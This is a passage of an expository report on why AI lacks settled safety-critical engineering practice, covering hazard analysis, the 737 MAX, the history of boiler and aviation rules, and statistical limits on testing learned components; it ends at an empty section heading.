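# The lack of settled engineering practice for AI in safety-critical systems

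## How safety-critical systems are built, and what settled practice means

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause other catastrophic harm. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, railway signals, car brakes and radiotherapy machines. Engineers largely agree on how to build these systems, committees have written the methods into standards, and people outside the company that builds a system check the result. Aviation's safety record is very good. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) gives the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights, which means a person could fly every day for roughly 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

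There is no comparable agreement for systems that learn their behaviour from data, whether camera-based pedestrian detectors in cars or general-purpose AI models. This may be because of the speed of AI progress, market pressure or a lack of scientific understanding. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the older practice consists of and how much of it no longer works for learned systems.

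### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a condition of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, gives the example of a delivery robot that travels too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot is in a hazardous condition even if it hits nobody, and safety engineers try to keep it out of that condition.

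Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A system counts as safe once its risk falls below what society tolerates in a given context. Nobody can calculate that tolerable level from physics. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, observe that people seem to tolerate death by car more readily than death by aircraft or train. Both have worked for decades on the assurance of critical software, which means producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its use, and they describe themselves as outsiders to AI development.

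Safety also differs from reliability. The Carnegie Mellon chapter uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A tank of flammable gas with thicker walls bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve can be safer.

Such a valve performs a safety function, and its safety integrity level (SIL) is a rating of how dependable that function has to be. The scale comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission. SIL 1 covers functions that reduce a risk by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100 (IEC, 2022). Each further level raises both bounds tenfold, so SIL 4 ends at 100,000. Suppose a machine without protection would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function with a reduction factor of 80 lengthens the interval to 80 × 10 = 800 years. The function falls in SIL 1 because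 80 is between 10 and 100.

### The traditional process in eight steps

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the traditional process in eight simplified steps. An aircraft autopilot can serve as the example throughout.

1. Environment. The engineers describe the world in which the autopilot will work: the airframe and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each one fails, and the pilots, who have had training.
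2. System requirements. These state what effect the autopilot is to have on that world and leave open how it does so. In altitude-hold mode, for instance, it keeps the aircraft within some range of a chosen altitude.
3. Hazard analysis. The engineers look for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm. One such hazard is an uncommanded pitch-down, in which the nose drops although nobody asked for it.
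4. Safety requirements. For each hazard the engineers set constraints and acceptable failure rates. In a civil aircraft no single fault may bring about a catastrophic failure. A typical target is that the failure should not occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type, or, in numbers, that its probability stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour.
5. Requirements validation. Here the engineers ask whether the safety requirements really eliminate or reduce all the hazards. Remedies can introduce hazards of their own. If the autopilot disconnects itself after a sensor fault, the pilots suddenly have to fly an aircraft with a faulty sensor, and the analysis has to cover that too. The loop repeats until the list of hazards stops changing.
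6. System specification. Only now do the engineers set down how the autopilot works: which sensors it reads, how it compares them, how far it may move the control surfaces. Anyone who comes across a new danger at this stage reports it to the systems engineers, and validation reopens.
7. Implementation and verification. Programmers write the software, and checkers establish that it satisfies the specification and the safety requirements. They mostly read the code, analyse it with tools and test it; mathematical proof is rare. A runtime monitor, a simpler part with its own assurance, can also watch the autopilot in flight and step in when it leaves safe limits. The more critical the function, the more independent the checkers must be of the developers.
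8. Assurance case. A structured argument, which many industries call a safety case, ties the evidence from all the earlier steps to the claim that the autopilot is safe enough for its use. The regulator can then challenge the argument before deciding whether the aircraft may enter service.

Verification means checking whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation means checking whether they built the right system. Engineers often draw the whole development process as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the complete system to increasingly detailed requirements for its parts. The right arm runs back up as engineers check each part, join the parts and check the assembly, each time against the requirements at the same height on the left. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, adds that several suppliers often share the work, and that each relies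 on precise specifications from the others. The V-model is also meant to reveal errors early, when they are cheap to correct.

### Where aircraft accidents come from

Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, although the methods of verification are quite elementary. They attribute all such accidents to failures in requirements validation, which they trace to mistakes about the environment, the requirements or the hazards, sometimes with wider organisational failure. They refer to long experience and much data but give no tally of accidents, so their claim is expert testimony. The British safety regulator's study of 34 incidents with control systems in chemical plants and machinery shows a similar but less stark pattern. IEC reports that the primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of those cases and in design and implementation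 in 15%.

Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an older aircraft with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in certain conditions. Boeing countered this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS acted when the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. It relied on one sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

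*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the sequence of events. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of a Lion Air aircraft read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The aircraft automatically trimmed its nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few inputs, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft read 59 degrees higher than the right one, and 157 people died.

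Boeing's hazard assessment had rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the stabiliser's movement. Boeing then had pilots try this in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a failed sensor. The pilots therefore never experienced the shaking control column and simultaneous warnings of conflicting airspeed and altitude that a failed sensor causes. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt as saying that the crews "did not react in the ways" that Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had assumed. Because the severity rating determines the safety requirements, Boeing had to verify the supporting systems only against the requirements for a major hazard.

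According to the NTSB's account, which is based on preliminary findings, the software worked as its designers intended but received a false input. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's diagnosis. The FAA's summary of its own review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022) listed the single sensor first among the safety issues, followed by the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

Institutions failed as well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how MCAS evolved from a relatively benign function into a much more aggressive one. The panel asked whether poor communication had kept people from working through the consequences. It also found that the certification had used some existing methods for assessing system integration and human factors only in part or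 not at all. Most broadly, it warned that as systems grow more complex, a manufacturer can comply with every applicable rule and standard and still produce an unsafe aircraft. The case matters for AI because better testing of a component against its specification would not have caught the error that brought down these two aircraft.

### Standards and regulations

Much of the traditional process is set out in consensus standards, which are technical documents that committees of companies, experts and authorities agree on. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), known to engineers as IEC 61508, sets general rules for safety functions that depend on electronics or software, from first concept to decommissioning. It is also the starting point for standards in particular industries. ISO 26262 covers the electronic systems of road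 vehicles, and DO-178C covers software in aircraft.

A regulation is legally binding, whereas a standard is only a recommendation until a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. The IEC does not certify anyone; independent bodies do. In American aviation, a federal regulation requires manufacturers to show that their aircraft systems meet safety requirements, and an FAA advisory circular describes an acceptable safety assessment. The NTSB explains that the assessment is not mandatory, but a manufacturer that omits it must demonstrate compliance in another way, such as flight tests. The FAA certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers. It does not certify software separately, because whether software is hazardous depends on the aircraft and on what the software does in it.

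Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail at random from wear. Systematic failures, caused by, for example, a wrong specification or a programming error, recur whenever the circumstances that trigger them recur, and IEC 61508 accepts that nobody can in general quantify their probability. The standard still lets a manufacturer that has met all its requirements claim the numerical target for a safety function. For software, a figure such as 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore reflects trust in a disciplined process more than measurement.

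### How a learned component comes about

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas a conventional component follows rules that engineers wrote. To make a pedestrian detector, people first collect street images and label them by drawing a box around every pedestrian. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), takes an image and produces a guess. A loss function ℓ measures how far the guess is from the label. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole collection, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f_θ is the network with parameters θ, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the n images and their labels. Finally, the developers count the network's errors on images not used in training.

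Other forms of training do not use such labels. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error, using numerical rewards for good results. In self-supervised learning, a network predicts one part of the data from the rest, such as the next word of a sentence. Large language models begin their training this way.

Developers are applying learned components to medical imaging, traffic control, self-driving vehicles, avionics, drones, underwater vehicles and mobile robots. These components are attractive because they can cope, at least partly, with places that nobody can map and model in advance. For example, a programmer cannot write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like.

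The difficulty is that nobody in this procedure writes a specification of correct behaviour. The data takes its place, as the National Academies put it, but the data never covers every possible input. One classifier meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Performance can also drop through distribution shift, when the data a component receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. This happens, for instance, when a hospital with many military veterans adopts an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients. Shaw reports the safety engineer Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V-model, because the V-model depends on rigorous checks at every level and a learned component offers only probabilities. Testing can make up for this only within statistical limits.

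Engineers usually treat the learned component as unreliable and rely on other parts of the system for safety. For example, a car might have a simple distance sensor that can apply the brakes regardless of the pedestrian detector's output. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of guard when checking an answer is easier than producing it.

### Engineered products and general-purpose models

How much of the traditional process still applies depends on where the learned component is used in the system. A carmaker that installs a pedestrian detector knows what the detector is for and can describe its operational domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work), list hazards and write safety requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the problems start at specification and verification, where engineers need to know how the component works and mostly do not.

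A general-purpose AI model, or foundation model, is a single trained model that many companies adapt for many uses. Its developer does not know whether it will be used to draft letters or advise the operators of a chemical plant, and so cannot properly describe the environment, analyse the hazards or validate requirements against them. This makes the first five steps difficult, as well as the later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave those five steps to the companies that build applications, and ask which general claims about the model would help those companies most. They also want developers to work through representative uses in detail. They think current commitments on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) concentrate on worst cases without explaining how those cases were chosen.

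The evidence for the two settings differs enough to treat them separately, but they can overlap. A company may put a general-purpose model into a narrow product because this costs less than a custom component, and the product then has the problems of both settings.

### Five marks of settled practice

Engineering practice is settled to the extent that it has five things: agreed written methods, evidence that the methods work, independent assessment, learning from accidents, and trained people. Conventional safety engineering has all five, though some imperfectly, and it would be unfair to hold AI to a higher standard than aircraft makers meet.

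When engineers agree on written methods, they can build on each other's results, and outsiders can see what someone has left out. Shaw defines engineering partly as applying the best-systematised knowledge available to practical problems. IEC 61508 and related standards are examples of such systematised knowledge.

The evidence that the methods work is more uneven. Accident rates support the aviation process as a whole, but they do not show how much each technique contributes. Shaw complains that software engineers have never systematically compared their assurance techniques, and proposes a "field guide" recording the cost, coverage and rigour of each. IEC 61508's requirements against systematic faults are likewise based on practical experience in industry.

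Independent assessment means that someone with no stake in the outcome examines the work and can reject it. The 737 MAX shows that this independence can weaken even while the formal procedure stays in place. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the Joint Authorities panel concluded the FAA had delegated too much of the certification to Boeing.

Learning from accidents requires records, investigators and the power to change designs. Flight recorders preserved the sensor readings from both crashes, and the FAA ordered new crew procedures nine days after the first. Those procedures did not prevent the second crash four months later. The Joint Authorities Technical Review then examined the certification process itself and recommended changes to rules the industry had used for decades.

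Trained people are the part of settled practice that a written standard can least supply. IEC 61508 requires the people who do the work to be competent, because hazard analysis depends on skill and experience that no checklist can replace. For learned systems, the relevant skills are split between machine learning researchers and safety engineers. The National Academies found that these groups have different methods, standards and cultures, and have very little to do with each other.

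## How steam boilers, aircraft and software acquired their engineering rules

People used steam, aircraft and software in dangerous settings long before they agreed on how to do so safely. Some computer scientists think machine learning is now at the same stage. The comparison is useful, but the histories are more complicated than the usual story of rules following a disaster.

### Steam boilers

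James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and more economical, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. His patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines, which were first widely used on steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992) tells this history as a warning to software engineers. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper in 2021.

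Engineers quickly learned how steam behaves in a cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion affects it. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. According to Leveson, this was because the engineers did not understand what went on inside boilers and had assumed that operators would be careful and capable. In practice, operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices. Builders also faced market pressure. Watt could warn the public about high-pressure engines, but if he refused to build them, less skilled engineers were willing to.

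Governments were slow to act. A British parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817, without result. In the United States, an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, and the federal government then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded, and they showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. But the Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few people working on the rivers knew of it.

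Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required an inspection every six months but did not specify what inspectors should check, and their only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, says Congress had to overcome opposition from owners, disagreement about the causes of explosions, and doubts about its constitutional power to regulate commerce. A second law, in 1852, made the government pay for inspections and let inspectors license engineers. It also introduced a yearly test in which inspectors filled the boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

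*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) examines whether these laws made a difference, using data on explosions, deaths and distances travelled on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. Deaths from explosions fell from 0.60 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.16 in 1850, before the second law. Over the same years, travel by passengers and crew grew from about 50 million to 1,624 million person-miles. Multiplying the rates by the distances gives about 30 deaths in 1825 and 256 in 1850, so the public saw deaths rise even though travel became safer per mile.

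The economists then fitted the logarithm of the explosion rate to the year, the age of the fleet, crowding, and a variable that switches from 0 to 1 after the 1852 law. The coefficient on the law variable was −1.049, which means the explosion rate was roughly 65% lower than the earlier trend would predict (e^(−1.049) ≈ 0.35). The 1838 law had no detectable effect, and neither did imaginary laws dated 1848 and 1850, which the economists tested as a check. The paper is a first draft with only 36 yearly observations, and other things changed at about the same time. New pumps kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened, and in 1849 the government circulated 10,000 copies of a report summarising the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the regulation did.

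Even with that uncertainty, the two laws suggest that inspection works better with an agreed test. Inspection without one had no measurable effect, while inspection with a simple test probably helped a great deal. The test was in use before engineers fully understood steam generation, an understanding that Leveson dates to well after the middle of the century, so a useful rule does not have to wait for a full theory. But the water test relied on the fact that a boiler that holds 150 psi will very probably hold 100. Engineers cannot make a similar inference about neural networks, because a pedestrian detector that works in heavy rain may still miss someone in sunshine.

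The 1852 law covered only steamboats, and boilers in American factories and locomotives kept exploding. Britain enforced high standards in the later nineteenth century, and by 1905 it had 14 deaths a year from boiler explosions, compared with 383 in the United States. No US state had a legal boiler code in the nineteenth century, according to *ASME's 140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. On 10 March 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117, by ASME's count.

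A five-person ASME board drafted a short set of rules, which the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. One rule limited cast-iron boilers to 25 psi, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. ASME published its first national code, the 1914 edition, in 1915, more than a century after Watt's patent expired. The code had 114 small pages and has since grown to 28 books.

### Aviation

Aircraft got international rules much sooner. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight in 1903, and the Paris Convention set some of the first international rules for aviation in 1919. Between that convention and the Chicago Convention of 1944, a mixture of national laws, agreements between pairs of countries and earlier conventions applied, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. The Chicago Convention laid the basis for the International Civil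 Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that has overseen world aviation since 1947. Governments wrote these rules by treaty, whereas a professional society wrote the American boiler code. These dates don't show how much safer the rules made flying.

Aviation's most distinctive contribution is its way of investigating accidents. Under ICAO's rules, a safety investigation establishes what happened and how to prevent it from happening again, and does not assign blame or liability. When steam boilers exploded, by contrast, owners and operators took most of the blame, and few people criticised the engineers who had designed the machines.

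Blaming the pilot can hide a design fault. Leveson cites a US Air Force study of 681 in-flight emergencies. In 659 of them the crew recovered from an equipment or maintenance problem, and only 10 involved pilot error. She also cites aerospace studies that attribute about 80% of pilot-related accidents to poor training or to controls and instruments designed without regard for their users. An investigator who stopped at "pilot error" would miss these causes, and the next aircraft would have the same controls. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, recommends aviation's culture of learning from failures for AI, and several others have recently called for an aviation-style regime.

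### Software

The term "software engineering" came into use before the field was an engineering discipline. NATO held a workshop by that name in 1968, and Shaw (2002), in *Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software*, describes the term as a statement of aspiration. It became popular in the 1970s as a label for a collection of management processes, tools and design activities. In the original version of the article, Shaw (1990) judged that the field was not yet a true engineering discipline but could become one.

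She reached that judgement by looking at how older fields had developed. One of her tables, which the National Academies printed, divides that development into three stages.

| | Craft | Commercial practice | Professional engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Virtuosos and amateurs | Skilled craftsmen | Educated professionals |
| How they work | Intuition and brute force | Established procedure | Analysis and theory |
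| How the field advances | Haphazardly, with much repetition | Practical refinement | Science |
| How knowledge spreads | Casually and unreliably | Training in mechanics | Professional education |

A field advances through contact between commerce and science, and above all through the writing down of what practitioners have learned. As a result, Shaw writes in *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, engineering enables "ordinary people to do things that formerly required virtuosos". Leveson gives an example from software. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, programmers found clever ways to write parsers, the programs that work out the grammatical structure of code. Once theorists had developed formal theories of grammar, a tool could generate parsers automatically, and programmers no longer had to craft a new one for each programming language.

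Engineers were using software in safety-critical systems before the rest of the field had matured in this way. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, left out the standard hardware interlocks because they believed software checks made them unnecessary. The machine gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the manufacturer eventually added hardware safety devices. Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that engineers in medicine, aviation, nuclear power and weapons were still often replacing hardware safeguards with software.

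Engineers responded to this lack of theory very differently in two reactor shutdown systems from around 1990. Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, kept its software to about 6,000 lines, used only the simplest coding techniques, and added hardware devices to catch some kinds of software error. The program was simple enough to check with mathematical techniques as well as tests. The system planned for the Sizewell B reactor in England had 100,000 lines and 300 to 400 microprocessors. It also combined the control and shutdown functions, which reactor designers normally keep completely independent. Leveson thought sophisticated verification techniques could not be applied to it.

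Software has no year like 1852 or 1914 in which it clearly received its rules. Committees wrote standards such as IEC 61508 and DO-178C for its most dangerous uses, and most other software has nothing comparable. In a 2015 conference talk, 47 years after the NATO workshop, Shaw was still asking how far the field had come towards being an engineering discipline (reported in InfoQ's *Software*, 2015).

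### The dispute over alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht won a test-of-time award for a paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, explains that he meant the field increasingly relied on tricks that work well in practice but that nobody understands properly. Its writer, who teaches cryptography, often says the same of that subject before Claude Shannon, and later Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, gave it a theory. In Shaw's table, such work belongs to the craft stage, which relies on intuition and brute force.

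Michael Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2018), he was concerned that public talk about AI hid the challenges of "intelligent infrastructure" and of systems that extend human intelligence. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*, considered Jordan's most important point to be that the fields built on data and learning need an engineering discipline, and that their systems "should be built to work as claimed". Rahimi complained of missing theory, while Jordan wanted a discipline that makes systems dependable. The boiler laws suggest that a field can develop some of that discipline before its theory is complete.

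Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, publicly rejected the comparison with alchemy (Synced, 2017). In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called it insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before their theory. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, the aeroplane preceded aerodynamics and the computer preceded computer science. He thought this order was natural because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice.

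LeCun also saw a danger in insisting on theory first. Neural networks already worked well, but researchers abandoned them for more than ten years because there was no mathematical guarantee that training would converge on a good solution. They favoured methods that had such a guarantee. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there. He agreed that the field needed better understanding, and told Rahimi to work on the theory himself. Criticising machine learning for lacking a theory, he wrote, was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz, physicists who helped develop thermodynamics.

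LeCun is right that invention came before theory, but his argument is a better defence of research than of putting poorly understood systems where they can kill people. An engineer can accept his account and still ask which uses should wait. Watt is an awkward example for LeCun because, although he built engines before thermodynamics existed, he kept to low pressure, thought high pressure too dangerous, and campaigned against the people who used it.

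Both sides were describing the field as it was in 2017 and 2018, before companies sold large language models to the public. Even then, machine learning fitted Shaw's stages imperfectly. Large companies were deploying it and universities were teaching it, which are signs of a later stage, but the way people designed networks still looked like craft. Software had also reached a mass market well before it had a mature engineering discipline.

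### How much evidence the older rules had

The established rules for safety-critical software rest on less evidence than their authority suggests, so anyone who calls machine learning a craft should be careful about comparing it with them. Leveson wrote in 1992 that her field was applying techniques, and even making them mandatory, without checking that they worked. For instance, supporters of formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check programs, had not shown that these methods led to fewer errors or safer programs. She argued that only experiments with people could settle the question, because people have to apply the methods.

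Her most detailed case is N-version programming. Separate teams write versions of the same program, and the computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where it protects against parts that fail at random. Most computerised commercial aircraft systems of the time used it, and government agencies certified systems partly because they used it.

The method's expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 10,000. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about 3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸ of inputs. But if programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so that any two versions have a tenth of their failures in common, two or more fail together on at least one input in 100,000, more than 300 times as often. These numbers are illustrative,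 but Leveson cites four experiments and a mathematical analysis that cast doubt on the assumption of independence.

She also criticized the standards themselves. Some used "integrity levels", a type of rating that IEC 61508 also uses, and so treated safety as if it were reliability. Companies with a financial interest in a technique sometimes dominated the drafting. Manufacturers might feel no duty to do more than a standard required. She preferred standards that set general criteria for an acceptable method and ensured that competent people chose the method.

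Software has changed a lot since 1992, but assurance techniques still lack the systematic comparison that Shaw called for in 2026. Few accepted methods for conventional software are backed by a controlled study proving that they prevent accidents, so it would be unfair to reject a method for assuring AI merely because it lacks one.

The older fields had other protections. Leveson attributed the small number of computer-related accidents to restraint in letting computers control dangerous equipment. Engineers kept hardware backups, and the better projects kept the software simple enough to inspect. Aviation also has a long safety record. A developer who puts a large neural network in charge of something dangerous, with no independent backup, relies on evidence as weak as that of the older fields but lacks the protections that made it tolerable.

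### What the analogy can support

People used boilers, aircraft and software before there were agreed engineering rules for them, and the rules came after accidents. It is therefore unsurprising that AI lacks settled practice today. These examples do not show that AI will develop settled practice, because people choose them knowing that each field ended up with rules for its most dangerous uses.

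The histories also provide no timetable for AI. American steamboats had an effective law 52 years after Watt's patent expired, but factory boilers had no national code until 114 years after. The physics was the same, so much of the delay must have come from politics and organisation. Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, expects AI to move faster than aviation did because "we already know what the destination looks like", by which he means independently verifiable safety assurance that countries trust. That is a reasonable hope for the institutions, which the AI field can copy, but it is less convincing for the technical tests they would apply, since a boiler inspector's test does not work on a neural network.

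Safety rules can also come before a disaster. Britain regulated high-voltage electricity extensively in the 1890s, and critics have blamed the rules for the country's slow adoption of it. Some insulation requirements were stricter than necessary and made installation expensive. British engineers replied that the rules reduced fires and injuries, and that accidents in the less regulated United States were so common as to be "part and parcel of the system". This was the opinion of people with a stake in the matter, not a measured comparison, but it suggests that a country can write rules early if it accepts the added expense and perhaps slower adoption. In the United States, the inventor Elihu Thomson tried a less expensive approach, promoting safety devices for high-voltage systems and arguing that the companies that led in making them would gain a commercial advantage.

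Disasters often come before engineering rules because they prompt legislators to act. Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter, who thought that the shock of explosions close to home moved lawmakers more than any calculation of risk. The Franklin Institute likewise got its money after the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded. But its researchers got their findings by deliberately bursting boilers in a quarry, which they could have done before anyone died.

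## Statistical and logical limits on showing that a learned component is safe

Engineers can burst a boiler to learn how it fails, but they would wait many lifetimes to see a dangerous failure that should occur less than once in a billion hours. They need other evidence, such as a long record without failures, knowledge of how the system works inside, or a separate safeguard that is easier to test. Part of this difficulty is older than machine learning and also affects ordinary software.

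### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour, and one failure does not make another more or less likely. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If λ were at or above some limit p, this probability would be at most e^(−pT), which equals 5% when pT = ln 20 ≈ 3. After about 3/p hours without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p.

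Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation assumes that test conditions match real use and that somebody notices every failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out similar figures at NASA. Their example was a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies under test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford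 more than ten copies.

Finding and fixing bugs during the test does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took failure data from six experimental programs and assumed that each program would keep improving at the same pace. Finding the last bug that kept a program from the target would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

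Statistical testing is more practical for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. An emergency shutdown system, for example, has to work only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers count its failures per demand. By the same formula, demonstrating a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 failure-free trials. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power did not allow anyone to assume a lower failure rate than this for safety-critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

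In aviation, by contrast, the committee that drafted DO-178B, the predecessor of today's standard for aircraft software, concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. It therefore set no numerical target for that probability and relied on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini considered this insufficient, although aviation's record since then has been very good. Their criticism is compatible with that record, because a system can be extremely reliable long before anyone can show that it is.

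### Test drives and rare deaths

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars, with miles in place of hours. In 2013 there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. A self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

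That figure is a lower bound because it assumes no deaths. To measure a death rate to within 20%, observers would have to count about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. He estimated that about a million miles would be enough, and pointed out that seat belts and air bags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal. This is a sensible way to get early evidence, but it assumes that a self-driving car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. A car that avoids minor bumps but occasionally hits a pedestrian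 at full speed would look safer than it is.

A larger fleet also shortens the testing. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 vehicles could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test". However, this exposes the public to the risk while the company collects the evidence.

### What frequent retraining changes

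These calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the test, but developers may change a learned component before the test ends. Suppose a developer has 10,000 units running continuously and retrains their learned component every 90 days. Each version accumulates 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million hours. If no unit fails, the developer can claim a failure rate below 3 / 21,600,000, or about 1.4 failures in ten million hours. That bound is about 140 times the aviation limit. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour within 90 days would take about 1.4 million units.

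Retraining twice as often halves the operating hours per version and so doubles the failure rate that the developer cannot rule out. Each version also starts with no operating record, although it may already be running in all 10,000 units, and its record is complete only when the developer withdraws it.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 10,000 units |
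|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (US road deaths, at 25 mph) | 11 million | 1,250 years | 46 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

The 90-day cycle matters most for the rates in the middle of this table. It leaves enough time to compare a version with human drivers, but not to show a rate of 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁹, a slower cycle would hardly help, because the developer would have to leave the component unchanged for 34 years. The speed of AI progress can therefore explain why some moderate claims lack evidence, but not why testing cannot demonstrate the aviation target, since it cannot do so for conventional software either.

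### When evidence can carry over

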